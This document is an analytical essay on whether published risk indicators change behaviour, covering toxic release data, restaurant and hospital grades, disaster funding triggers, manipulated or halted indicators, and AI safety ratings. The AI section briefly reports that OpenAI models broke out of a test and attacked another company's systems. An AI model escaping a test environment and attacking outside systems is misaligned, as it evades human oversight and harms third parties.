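Congress created the US Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. Every year, factories and some other industrial sites must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each site. The law did not limit releases or penalize large ones. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a critical article in the California Law Review, the Inventory looked like an immediate success, and enthusiasts called it "revolutionary".

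Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999, and more slowly after that. In 2022, 21,752 sites reported releasing 3.3 billion pounds, 21 percent less than in 2013, according to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*.

Investors may have been one reason for the early fall in emissions. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the first figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The losses were small, averaging $4 million to $6 million of a company's market value, according to Resources' *The Green and the Gold*. The magazine suggests that investors expected the companies to face legal liabilities, higher costs of complying with regulation or a loss of public goodwill. The first two depend on courts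 and regulators, so investors may partly have been guessing at future policy.

The link between share prices and later cuts does not prove that share prices caused the cuts. A company whose figures shocked investors probably had unusually high releases, which may have been cheaper to cut. Campaigners and regulators could also read the figures, and may have pressed the company to act.

Another finding fits badly with the idea that share prices drove the cuts. Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell used an expansion of the Inventory's list of chemicals to see which sites improved most once they had to disclose. They report in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* that privately owned sites improved more than those of publicly traded companies, although private owners have no share price to protect. Sites close to their company's headquarters also improved more than distant ones. Large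 sites did worse than small ones only where there were few other sites nearby, perhaps because a dominant local employer can ignore its neighbours.

### How much of the fall was real?

Companies compile the figures themselves and may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported total even if actual releases stay the same. A site also has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount. According to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026), the threshold is 100 pounds a year for sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate, which the EPA added in February 2026, so a site that cuts its use from 101 pounds to 99 can stop reporting it.

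Totals also change when the rules on who must report change. Reported releases rose by 1 percent from 2021 to 2022, and EPA's *TRI National Analysis* (2024) attributes the rise to natural gas processing plants. Many of these plants were reporting for the first time, so the rise did not mean that their neighbours were in more danger than the year before.

Some of the fall would probably have happened without the Inventory. The EPA attributes the decline since 2013 mainly to metal mines, which disposed of less waste on land, and electric utilities, which drove the fall in air releases. A mine's figure depends heavily on the amount and content of the rock it digs up. Utilities were closing coal plants in those years, partly because gas was cheap. Manufacturers, which make up 88 percent of the sites that report, are a fairer test of public pressure. Their releases fell by 15 percent between 2014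 and 2023, according to the EPA.

Ordinary regulation also contributed to the fall in releases. A study of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants found that releases fell more at those also subject to rules that make companies draw up their own plans for managing pollution, according to a summary published by EPA. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* goes further, concluding that disclosure rules in environmental law mostly fail to change behaviour, and that those that work do so through legal consequences, with persuasion and market pressure counting for little. That seems too strong for the Inventory's first years, when companies promised cuts before anyone could have sued them over the figures. But there is no comparable United States without an Inventory, so the share of the 45 percent that publication caused is unknown.

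### A pound is not a unit of danger

The Inventory measures releases in pounds, but some chemicals are thousands of times more toxic than others. Suppose a factory releases 10,000 pounds of a mild chemical and 100 pounds of one that is 1,000 times as toxic per pound. If each pound of the mild chemical counts as one unit of risk, the total risk is 10,000 + 100 × 1,000 = 110,000 units. If the factory halves its releases of the mild chemical, the pounds released fall by about 50 percent and the risk by less than 5 percent. If it stops releasing the toxic one instead, the pounds fall by 1 percent and the risk by 91 percent. If it replaces 5,000 pounds of the mild chemical with 50 more pounds of the toxic one, the pounds fall by almost half while the risk rises by about 40 percent.

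US states used the data differently, so researchers could compare their approaches. Some states passed on only the raw figures for their own plants, while others turned the figures into reports and analysis. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that passing on raw data lowered the number of pounds released but had little effect on health risks. Processed reports significantly reduced those risks. They concluded that simply distributing the data was ineffective and in some cases counterproductive.

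States choose whether to process their data, and those that pay analysts to do so may also have stricter inspectors or more active campaigners. The finding is still plausible, because the arithmetic predicts the same result for companies that want a better number at the lowest cost.

Processed reports are also easier for a government to drop. The EPA has long published estimates of the cancer risk from air pollution, which communities have used to hold polluters accountable. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported in August that that year's estimates were missing, though the Inventory itself was still growing.

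### Do inspectors come more often or less?

Publication could also make a danger worse if regulators rely on the public to monitor it. An agency with too few inspectors might decide that neighbours and investors are already watching the factories in the Inventory, and send its staff elsewhere. The public would then be safer only if this scrutiny reduced the danger more than the lost inspections would have.

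Zhengyan Li, who studies public administration at the University of Hong Kong, at first seemed to have found this. A conference paper, *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities* (Li, 2019), reported that regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, significantly reduced their activities at sites that disclosed in the Inventory. The later article, *Bureaucratic response to performance information* (Li, 2023), reported the opposite, that regulators inspected sites more after the sites began to disclose. Li's summary, *Increased transparency can empower regulators to look more closely* (2024), puts the increase at 27 percent relative to sites that did not have to disclose.

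The published article deserves more weight than the conference paper, but their opposite results in the same setting suggest that the answer depends on how one sets up the comparison. The results may differ partly because Li counted inspections in the article and regulatory activities in general in the conference paper.

Li then examined why inspections had increased. They rose most at sites with worse records, which suggests that regulators had learned something new. They did not rise most in places with educated, densely settled and politically active residents, as they should have if inspectors were responding to public pressure. Those traits are rough measures of public pressure, but the contrast with the Chinese polluters makes sense. Chinese regulators already had the hourly readings, so only publicity could prompt them to act, whereas the Inventory gave US regulators new information.

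Extra inspections count as policy changes, and some of the cleanup that companies seem to have done on their own may have been a response to inspectors. The Inventory is therefore weaker evidence that publication alone can reduce a danger than its supporters thought.

### Letters in the window

Restaurants are a simpler case, since the customer can read the grade before walking in. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades after a television station used hidden cameras in November 1997 to show filthy restaurant kitchens. The county voted for the grades a month later, and they started in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring the kitchens for years, but restaurants had not posted the results in their windows.

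The success of the Los Angeles grades made them the model for Fung and colleagues' theory of disclosure. The evidence for that success comes from *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, in which Jin and Leslie found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B. Inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California.

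Later evidence has weakened the hospital result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected records covering a much longer period and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before grading began. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Producers then introduced stricter safety measures, and the outbreak was already fading when restaurants began posting grades. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, had almost the same fall in illness as Los Angeles.

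| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles (grades from 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, they found a similar apparent effect of grades in places that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the whole state, and most of Northern California never had the outbreak.

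Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Chains with kitchens in both places could have had that effect, but it is hard to see why salmonella would then fall by 41 percent in Orange County in 1998 and by only 20 percent in Los Angeles, where the grades were, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

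The grades may still have reduced illness. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so the numbers vary widely, and *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, an earlier version of the study by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, says that better methods could miss even a large effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The finding that illness fell seems to have influenced policy more reliably than the grades influenced illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grades since the original study, and someone cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues found.

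Grades can also fail because of how inspectors award them. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concentrating on San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grade was as uninformative to diners as a permanent yellow alert was to police chiefs. New York's scores varied, but a good score hardly predicted a clean kitchen at a later inspection. There was no discernible fall in food-related illness after the city introduced letter grades in 2010. Inspectors also spent time settling disputes over grades that they could have spent on more dangerous kitchens. This is a clearer case of disclosure taking resources from enforcement than anything in the Inventory.

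Ho's study and the Los Angeles one therefore conflict less than they seem to. Jin and Leslie's surviving results are about whether restaurants and diners respond to a grade, while Ho asked whether the grade is reliable. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, also found that diners respond. Posting hygiene scores online reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that got a warning were less likely to get another. If the score is mostly noise, though, customers are avoiding restaurants that were just unlucky, and an owner who has cleaned up may see no reward.

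### Public reports and private ones in Wisconsin

A study of Wisconsin hospitals lets us separate the effect of information from the effect of publicity. In the autumn of 2001, a group of employers around Madison published QualityCounts, a report comparing deaths and complications at 24 local hospitals. The employers put it in the newspaper and sent it to employees' homes. Researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report.

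Nine months later, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, asked the hospitals which of seven kinds of improvement work they were doing in maternity care. Hospitals in the public report averaged 3.4 kinds, those with a private report 2.5 and those with none 2.0. The gap was wider among the 34 hospitals with poor maternity scores, which thought heavy bleeding after birth was a major reason for their scores. Seven of the eight in the public report (88 percent) were working to reduce such bleeding, compared with four of the 15 with a private report (27 percent) and one of the 11 with none (9 percent).

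The hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own results as the hospitals in the public one, so the gap between them looks like an effect of publicity. Managers in the public report acted without being persuaded by it. They rated its validity lower than the other managers did, and those with the worst maternity scores rated it lowest of all.

The researchers could not randomly choose which hospitals went into the public report, which covered the 24 in the area where the employers bought care. These hospitals resembled the others in size and earlier results, but the employers had already been pressing them for better care, which may have made them more willing to respond. The hospitals also reported their own efforts to improve, and those that had just appeared in the newspaper had the most reason to exaggerate.

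The follow-up used patient outcomes instead, so it did not rely on hospitals' descriptions of themselves. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, found that only one of the eight hospitals with poor maternity scores in the public report still scored worse than expected two years later. About two-thirds of the poor scorers with private reports still did, and almost as large a share of those with no report. Poor scorers often improve by luck alone, but that should have happened in all three groups. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size, they found no difference between public and private reports, because one large hospital in the public report had got worse. The difference returned when they left that hospital out, so the result is encouraging but not secure.

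Patients did not shift from low-rated to high-rated hospitals, and only 4 percent of the people who had come across the report soon after its release had used it to choose or recommend one. More than 85 percent of doctors in the area were tied to a particular hospital, so changing hospital meant changing doctor. People did remember which hospitals had done badly, however, and Hibbard and colleagues conclude that hospitals were protecting their reputations. Reputation was also worth money, since these hospitals received an average of $250,000 a year from fund-raising.

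Similar reports elsewhere had mixed results. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003), in *Employers' efforts to measure and improve hospital quality*, interviewed employers and hospitals in eleven communities with report cards. Some of the cards led to improvements, but others had less impact because employers and hospitals fought over how to measure quality, whether to publish the results and whether to tie money to them.

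### Dangers without an address

A factory, a kitchen and a maternity ward each have an address, so people know whom to blame. People can also respond in ways the managers would dislike. Diners can eat elsewhere and investors can sell their shares. As the Wisconsin hospitals show, people can respond without going elsewhere, since donors and neighbours can think less of a hospital they still use. The managers can also fix the problem themselves, by cleaning a kitchen or training staff to treat bleeding sooner.

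Published figures can identify the sources of some dangers to a whole society. The EPA has collected data on greenhouse gas emissions from thousands of individual sites, and *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026), by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental data, uses them to assign responsibility for climate change. Nuclear weapons belong to nine governments, and ratings of AI developers identify individual companies. But nobody can say in advance where a pandemic will start.

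The audience is the harder condition to meet. Toffel and Dowell doubted that greenhouse gas figures would put the same pressure on companies as toxic ones, because the harm is global and a plant's neighbours have no special reason to complain. If a plant does $1 million of damage a year, 1,000 neighbours sharing it equally each lose $1,000 and may well complain, while eight billion people sharing it equally each lose about a hundredth of a cent. Toffel and Dowell thought that cities with their own climate plans might supply some of the missing pressure.

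A single company also has less control over climate change than a restaurant has over the safety of its food. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen protects its own diners, whatever other restaurants do. A company that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions alone pays the whole cost but removes only a small part of the danger, and it may lose customers to a cheaper rival that cut nothing. Its managers could want lower emissions and still wait for a law that binds their competitors too.

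## What happens when money or reputation depends on an indicator?

Most of the indicators described so far don't oblige their targets to respond to a bad reading. Governments and donors can create some obligation by agreeing in advance what will happen at a given reading and committing the money before anyone knows whether the danger will come. But when money or careers depend on an indicator, some people have a reason to change the reading.

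### Deciding before the warning arrives

A funding trigger needs a measurement that everyone accepts and a threshold, such as a forecast that a river has at least a 50% chance of severe flooding within ten days. A donor sets money aside and signs an agreement to release it when the forecast reaches the threshold. The agencies that will spend the money decide in advance how to use it, list the families they would help, and collect the details of their mobile-money accounts. When the forecast reaches the threshold, the money goes out without anyone having to persuade a minister first.

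With a trigger, the donor in the toy rule still compares pL + S with C, but only once, in a quiet month. The trigger also reduces the part of C that comes from fear of blame, because no single official chose to pay.

The donor also has to decide how many false alarms to accept. In the Kenyan district of Wajir, early action breaks even at a 33 percent chance of crisis. If the donor sets the trigger there and the forecasts are accurate, two out of three forecasts of exactly 33 percent will not be followed by a crisis. Payouts on those forecasts are an expected result of the trigger, but a newspaper may treat them as mistakes. A threshold of 80 percent would produce fewer such payouts, but the money would come later and miss more crises.

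In 2020, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund agreed to pay for aid in Bangladesh if flood forecasts for the Jamuna river passed two thresholds. The earlier one started preparations and the later one released the aid. The forecasts passed both in the first half of July, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households along the river, roughly $1.2 million in all.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received a cash transfer with similar ones that did not. Those that received the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better than the other households, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed on less costly terms.

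The households were not chosen at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. A bigger problem is that the study mainly compares early cash with no cash. The argument for triggers is that early money does more good than the same money a month or two later, and testing that would require a third group that received $53 after the water went down. One flood also cannot show how often the trigger would release money when no flood follows.

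### Drought on a map, money in the bank

The United States has a much older trigger for payments to farmers. Every week, federal scientists and the University of Nebraska's National Drought Mitigation Center publish the US Drought Monitor, a map with five categories from "abnormally dry" to "exceptional drought". Congress wrote these categories into farm law in 2008, so livestock farmers get payments for lost pasture when their county reaches a set category during the grazing season. Under the 2014 version of the law, eight straight weeks of severe drought brought one monthly payment, and any period of extreme drought, the next category up, brought three. In 2025 Congress cut the eight-week requirement to four.

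The farmer doesn't have to wait for an official to declare a disaster, and a senator can't hold up the money for one county. However, the payments make up for a loss that has already begun. They don't make the next drought less harmful, and may even encourage ranchers to keep more cattle than dry land can feed.

The map's makers combine rainfall, soil moisture and river flow with reports from local observers, and farmers can also send in reports. Because the map has become valuable, a rancher just outside an extreme-drought boundary has a reason to describe a very dry field. It is hard to tell whether such reports shift the boundaries, because no instrument measures "extreme drought" directly.

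### Bargaining before the alarm

Triggers are simplest when one organisation pays and instruments measure the indicator. Terrorism alerts instead relied on secret intelligence, and cities and companies had to pay for the guards. Shapiro and Cohen therefore proposed that the government negotiate with those cities and companies before issuing any alert.

Under their plan, a colour alone would call only for cheap steps that help in any emergency, such as updating the phone numbers of other agencies. The White House could add specific measures for one region, such as escorts for certain hazardous shipments or twice as many guards at named factories. Everyone would agree beforehand on what kind of intelligence justified each measure, and costlier measures would need stronger evidence. A company asked to double its guards would then have a rough idea of how serious the intelligence was without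 seeing it.

Negotiation would also expose conflicting plans. One major city planned to evacuate people into a neighbouring state after a radioactive "dirty bomb" but had not told the state, whose plan for a red alert included closing highways.

A plan can still fail if its assumptions are wrong. Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the standard procedures for containing an oil spill assumed calm seas, when a spill was least likely. In rougher water, crews could not use the booms and skimmers.

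The proposal is weaker than a true trigger, because cities and companies could still refuse to act. It would also cost money and reveal some of the government's worries. Local governments never wrote the protocols for the original colour code, partly because they would have paid for the work and got nothing back. Shapiro and Cohen suggested making participation a condition of federal security grants, starting with the 46 most threatened urban areas. The notices that replaced the colours in 2011 give advice instead of activating negotiated measures, so they are not a test of the proposal.

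### Cleaner numbers, same air

All of these arrangements rely on nobody manipulating the readings once money or reputation depends on them. Chinese air pollution data are a good test of this. Cities used to run their own monitors, and higher officials judged local leaders partly on the results. From about 2013, the national government introduced automatic monitors that sent it the readings directly.

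Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and after the switch to automated monitoring. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35 percent at once and stayed higher. A city that would have reported 100 now reported 135, so the old figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Since cities switched on different days, a spell of bad weather can't explain the jump.

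The underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Some of it may have come from bad equipment, which was probably more common in poorer cities, so 35 percent is better read as an upper limit on deliberate falsification. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that the false figures had led residents to protect themselves too little.

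The worst tampering with the Doing Business ranking happened inside its publisher, the World Bank. The bank paused the ranking in August 2020 after finding irregularities, and its internal auditors reviewed the data later that year. In September 2021 the bank released an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale and ended the ranking the same day.

The investigators found that senior leaders had pressured staff over China's position in the 2018 edition while the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Staff changed some of the data, and China ranked 78th instead of 85th. The investigators also found improper changes to data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her role.

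The ranking's influence on governments made this worse. The Bank came under pressure over a difference of seven places because investors and presidents took the ranking seriously. The Bank also depended on the governments it graded, whereas small campaign groups usually don't.

### A spike just below the line

One would expect money to push hunger figures up. IPC figures guide more than $6 billion of aid a year, and an area officially needs urgent action once at least 20 percent of its people are in phase 3 ("crisis") or worse on the IPC scale. In interviews with more than 20 people who make or use the assessments, researchers repeatedly heard that the numbers were too high. One donor said the working groups had an incentive to inflate them to bring in funding.

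The same researchers, Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim, then found the opposite in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, which examines almost 10,000 assessments from 2017 to 2023. One of its tests looks for bunching, an unnatural clustering of results on one side of a threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifications based only on hunger would put 900 areas at 15 percent of people in crisis, 800 at 20 percent, 700 at 25 and 600 at 30. The count falls gradually because the 20 percent line is administrative, and hunger does not change abruptly there. If the records instead show 1,300 areas at 15 percent, then 650, 550 and 500, there are 400 too many just below the line and 400 too few at or above it. Somebody probably placed doubtful cases below the line. If the committees had been trying to attract aid, the excess would be at 20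 percent or just above it.

The real records look much like the invented ones. Compared with a smooth curve, Lentz and colleagues found 46 percent more areas at 15 percent, 3 percent fewer at 20, 15 percent fewer at 25 and 19 percent fewer at 30. The shortfall at 20 percent could be chance. The surplus below 20 percent roughly equalled the shortage at 20 percent and above.

Bunching explains only a little of the undercount. For 1,849 assessments in 15 countries, the researchers also had the survey indicators the committees had used, such as diet scores and measures of how families cope with shortages. The average of those indicators implied that 293.1 million people were in crisis or worse. The committees had counted 226.9 million, which is 66.2 million, or more than a fifth, fewer. The researchers roughly estimate that shifting areas around the 20 percent line accounts for about 6.5 percent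 of that gap.

An average of survey indicators can also be wrong. Local analysts may know that one indicator misleads in their country, although leaving out any single indicator did not change the result. Committees may also have allowed for food aid they expected to arrive, and data from Afghanistan gave weak support for that. The "one in five" figure is therefore less certain than the bunching, which doesn't depend on the choice of indicators.

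The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed, and did not appear among people in phase 4 or worse, where the guidance is clearer. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Baylis suggests that the committees fear being accused of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount". Outsiders cannot check this because the committees meet behind closed doors. If Baylis is right, the suspicion that humanitarian numbers are exaggerated has contributed to the undercount, and donors who discount the numbers further add to the error.

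### When the readings stop

A government that dislikes a reading can also get rid of whoever produces it. Ethiopia expelled the IPC in 2021 after the UN warned of a man-made famine there, according to GBH's *In 1985, famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025). The government accused the officials of meddling in its internal affairs.

In 2025 the United States stopped two of its own indicators. One was FEWS NET, its famine warning system. Context's *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts* reports that FEWS NET's contractor received a stop-work order on 27 January, as part of a freeze on almost all foreign aid, and that the website went offline two days later. The network's manager told Emanuel (2025), in *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom*, that this had never happened before in its 40 years. FEWS NET returned in late June and described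 the gap as a "brief pause" during a review of foreign assistance.

The shutdown affected everything at once, so there is little reason to think anyone wanted to hide famine in particular. Losing FEWS NET may not have mattered much at first. In *A US-run system alerts the world to famines* (Kent, 2025), food security expert Daniel Maxwell said that the freeze on food aid was doing more damage, but that without FEWS NET the US government would soon have no good way to decide where to send any remaining food.

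A narrower gap in FEWS NET's famine warnings in 2026 is harder to explain. That summer it stopped updating its Somalia page, and in August it left Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan out of a regular outlook on food needs, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). The Trump administration had cut aid to all three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former aid official who now runs Refugees International, thinks officials did not want their own system "documenting the damage of their own decisions".

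The State Department answered that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities". Konyndyk's explanation could still be right, since avoiding embarrassment could count as a policy priority. After aid groups and former officials protested, the department said reports on the three countries would resume in September. FEWS NET had also published nothing on the hunger crisis in Gaza since the autumn of 2025.

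The other stoppage came on 4 March 2025, when the State Department stopped sending readings from its embassy air monitors to the public website. The monitors had probably helped to clean the air in their cities. The department blamed "funding constraints", but it told embassies to keep the monitors running and said that sharing could resume if the money returned. The saving was small. According to Hasan and Myllyvirta, about 70 monitors were in use, and each cost less than $10,000 a year. They count six countries that lost all air quality monitoring and 28 that lost their only government monitors of that quality.

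NPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026) describes a study of 46 cities where the monitoring stopped. Satellite readings of pollution showed no trend in the 300 days before the stoppage, but had risen by roughly 30 percent three to four months after it. The researchers estimate that this amounts to only about 4 percent more fine particles at ground level. The increase was larger in cities with fewer other monitors, as one would expect if polluters had been holding back because of the embassy readings. Pollution later fell somewhat.

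The study can't establish why pollution rose. According to NPR, the researchers compared the same cities before and after, so the weather or another change in mid-2025 could account for some of the rise. In September 2026 the department said it was restoring public reporting but gave no date.

Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a World Health Organization journal accepted their study of pollution in five Indian cities, then withdrew the acceptance because the embassy data behind it were no longer public.

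### Crossing a line and moving it

Officials can also change what a reading means without changing the reading itself. In a well-documented case from government finance, countries that joined the euro agreed to keep their annual deficits to 3 percent of national income or face a procedure that could end in fines. Portugal exceeded the limit in 2001 and had to go through the procedure. Germany and France then exceeded it too.

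In November 2003 the European Commission asked finance ministers to take the next step towards sanctions against Germany and France for exceeding the EU's deficit limit, but the ministers put the procedure on hold. The European Court of Justice annulled their decision in 2004, but the following year governments rewrote the rules to allow more exceptions and more time to correct deficits. Defenders of the change reasonably argued that cutting spending in a weak economy can make things worse. But governments changed the rules only after the euro area's two largest economies had exceeded the limit, and the ministers who voted in 2003 were deciding whether to enforce a rule that might one day be enforced against their own countries.

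The same thing can happen to limits on danger. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9, and estimated that this could prevent up to 4,500 early deaths a year. In November 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to strike down the lower limit, according to Eos' *EPA to Abandon Stricter PM2.5 Air Pollution Limits*. It said the agency had skipped steps that Congress required when it made the 2024 rule. The choice of limit determines whether a county with 10 micrograms in its air complies, but does not by itself change the air its residents breathe.

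Waivers are less visible than a new limit. Regulators can leave wildfire smoke and planned burns out of the count for some US air standards, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Klamath Falls now meets federal air quality standards* (2026). This is reasonable because a town can't stop smoke from a distant fire, and planned burns can prevent worse fires. But residents still breathe the smoke, and with enough exclusions they can use the figure to judge whether their town is at fault but no longer to judge how dangerous the air is.

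### Which safeguards work?

Automatic measurement has the best evidence behind it, because of the Chinese comparison. People can still interfere with the instruments. In 2016 officials in Xi'an blocked the air intakes of monitors with cotton, and a court later jailed them. But tampering with a monitor is riskier than writing down a lower number. Automatic measurement suits air, rivers and rainfall, but no machine can count hungry families or judge how well a country regulates business.

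When money or reputation depends on an indicator, it helps to have more than one publisher. Alex de Waal, a famine researcher at Tufts University, argues that FEWS NET, the US-funded famine warning network, is needed even where the IPC works, because the IPC relies on the host government. In 2025 Ethiopia had neither, and de Waal said there was not enough data to judge a looming food crisis. FEWS NET can work without Ethiopia's permission, but it depends on US funding.

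Publishers that look separate may also share a source. Much of the world's hunger analysis relied on FEWS NET's data, and low-cost air sensors need a high-grade monitor nearby for calibration. In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to stop making large polluters report their greenhouse gas emissions. Outside groups offered to fill the gap, but some of their estimates use federal data. In WIRED's *The EPA is ending greenhouse gas data collection*, a former senior agency official said these groups could approximate the reporting system but not replace it.

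Local publishers of air quality data cost less than one might expect, though a government can shut them down more easily than an embassy. *Air pollution monitoring investment offers 'high return' on health* (Jha, 2025), a Semafor news report, describes a University of Chicago analysis that found 83 countries where $50,000 to $100,000 a year could improve air quality. One of the university's first grants went to a lung institute in The Gambia, which now runs a network of low-cost sensors and worked with the state to install the country's first high-grade monitor.

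Published methods help outsiders find mistakes, as long as the raw data are public too. Lentz and colleagues could detect the bias in the IPC's figures because the IPC invited an evaluation in 2021 and many of the underlying indicators were available. They could not see how the committees reached agreement. Doing Business also published its method, but staff still changed the numbers that went into it. Publishing a threshold lets people aim for the side of it that benefits them, though a trigger can hardly work if its threshold is secret.

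The Bank's case suggests that the publisher should also be independent of those it grades. Agreements that use an indicator to trigger payments should name a second source and specify who decides on payment if neither is available. A relief fund that had tied its payments to FEWS NET alone would have had no reading in February 2025, and so would have paid nothing, however bad the hunger was.

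## What have public AI risk indicators achieved so far?

Most public indicators of AI risk date from 2023 or later, so they have had little time to change anything. Journalists quote them, advisers to governments use a few of them, and one has led companies to publish information they had kept private. Nobody has documented a case of a government passing a law or issuing an order because of an indicator. The US government started to take AI risk more seriously in 2026, but only after AI systems had visibly misbehaved, which is a more obvious explanation for the change than any indicator.

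### A clock for AI

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024, modelled on the Doomsday Clock. Midnight stands for the point at which AI systems acting without human oversight become dangerous to humanity. According to the project's main page, *AI Safety Clock*, IMD's researchers track how well AI reasons, how independently it acts, and how far it can affect the physical world. They also consider laws and companies' safety policies. Their software gathers material from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and they combine this material with expert opinion. They do not publish a formula for converting it into minutes to midnight.

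The hand of IMD's clock has only moved closer to midnight. It started at 29 minutes to midnight and, according to IMD (2025), stood at 26 in December 2024, 24 in February 2025 and 20 in September 2025. IMD (2026) announced a move to 18 on 16 March 2026, citing the spread of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in business software and the growing military use of AI. The clock still stood at 18 in early September, although it was publicly known by then that OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked another company's systems, which is close to the danger the clock is supposed to track. Because IMD resets the clock only every few months, it works poorly as an alarm. The Doomsday Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis either.

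The hand of IMD's AI Safety Clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months. At that pace, it would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. IMD says the clock is not a prediction, but people naturally read a countdown as one. IMD will therefore eventually have to slow the hand or explain what reaching midnight meant.

IMD wants its AI Safety Clock to "drive public discourse, influence policy, and engage business leaders", and pitches it to the mainstream press for that reason. There is no evidence that the clock has influenced policy. A statistical link between the clock and new laws wouldn't be evidence, because IMD takes regulation into account when it sets the hand, much as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists responds to treaties when it sets the Doomsday Clock. The FAQ on the AI Safety Clock's main page is out of date. It still gives the reading as 29 minutes to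 midnight and describes SB 1047, a California bill, as promising, although the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The Doomsday Clock, which now also takes AI into account, has a much larger audience.

### Report cards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades AI companies from A to F. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the purpose as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so the grades are meant to work through publicity. The Institute's staff collect public documents and send the companies a survey. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The Institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4, a B is 3 and so on), averages the reviewers' grades within each area, and then averages the six area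 scores.

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index came out in December 2024. According to United Nations University, it gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. The table shows the scores of the seven companies that appeared in all three later editions (*AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition).

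| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |

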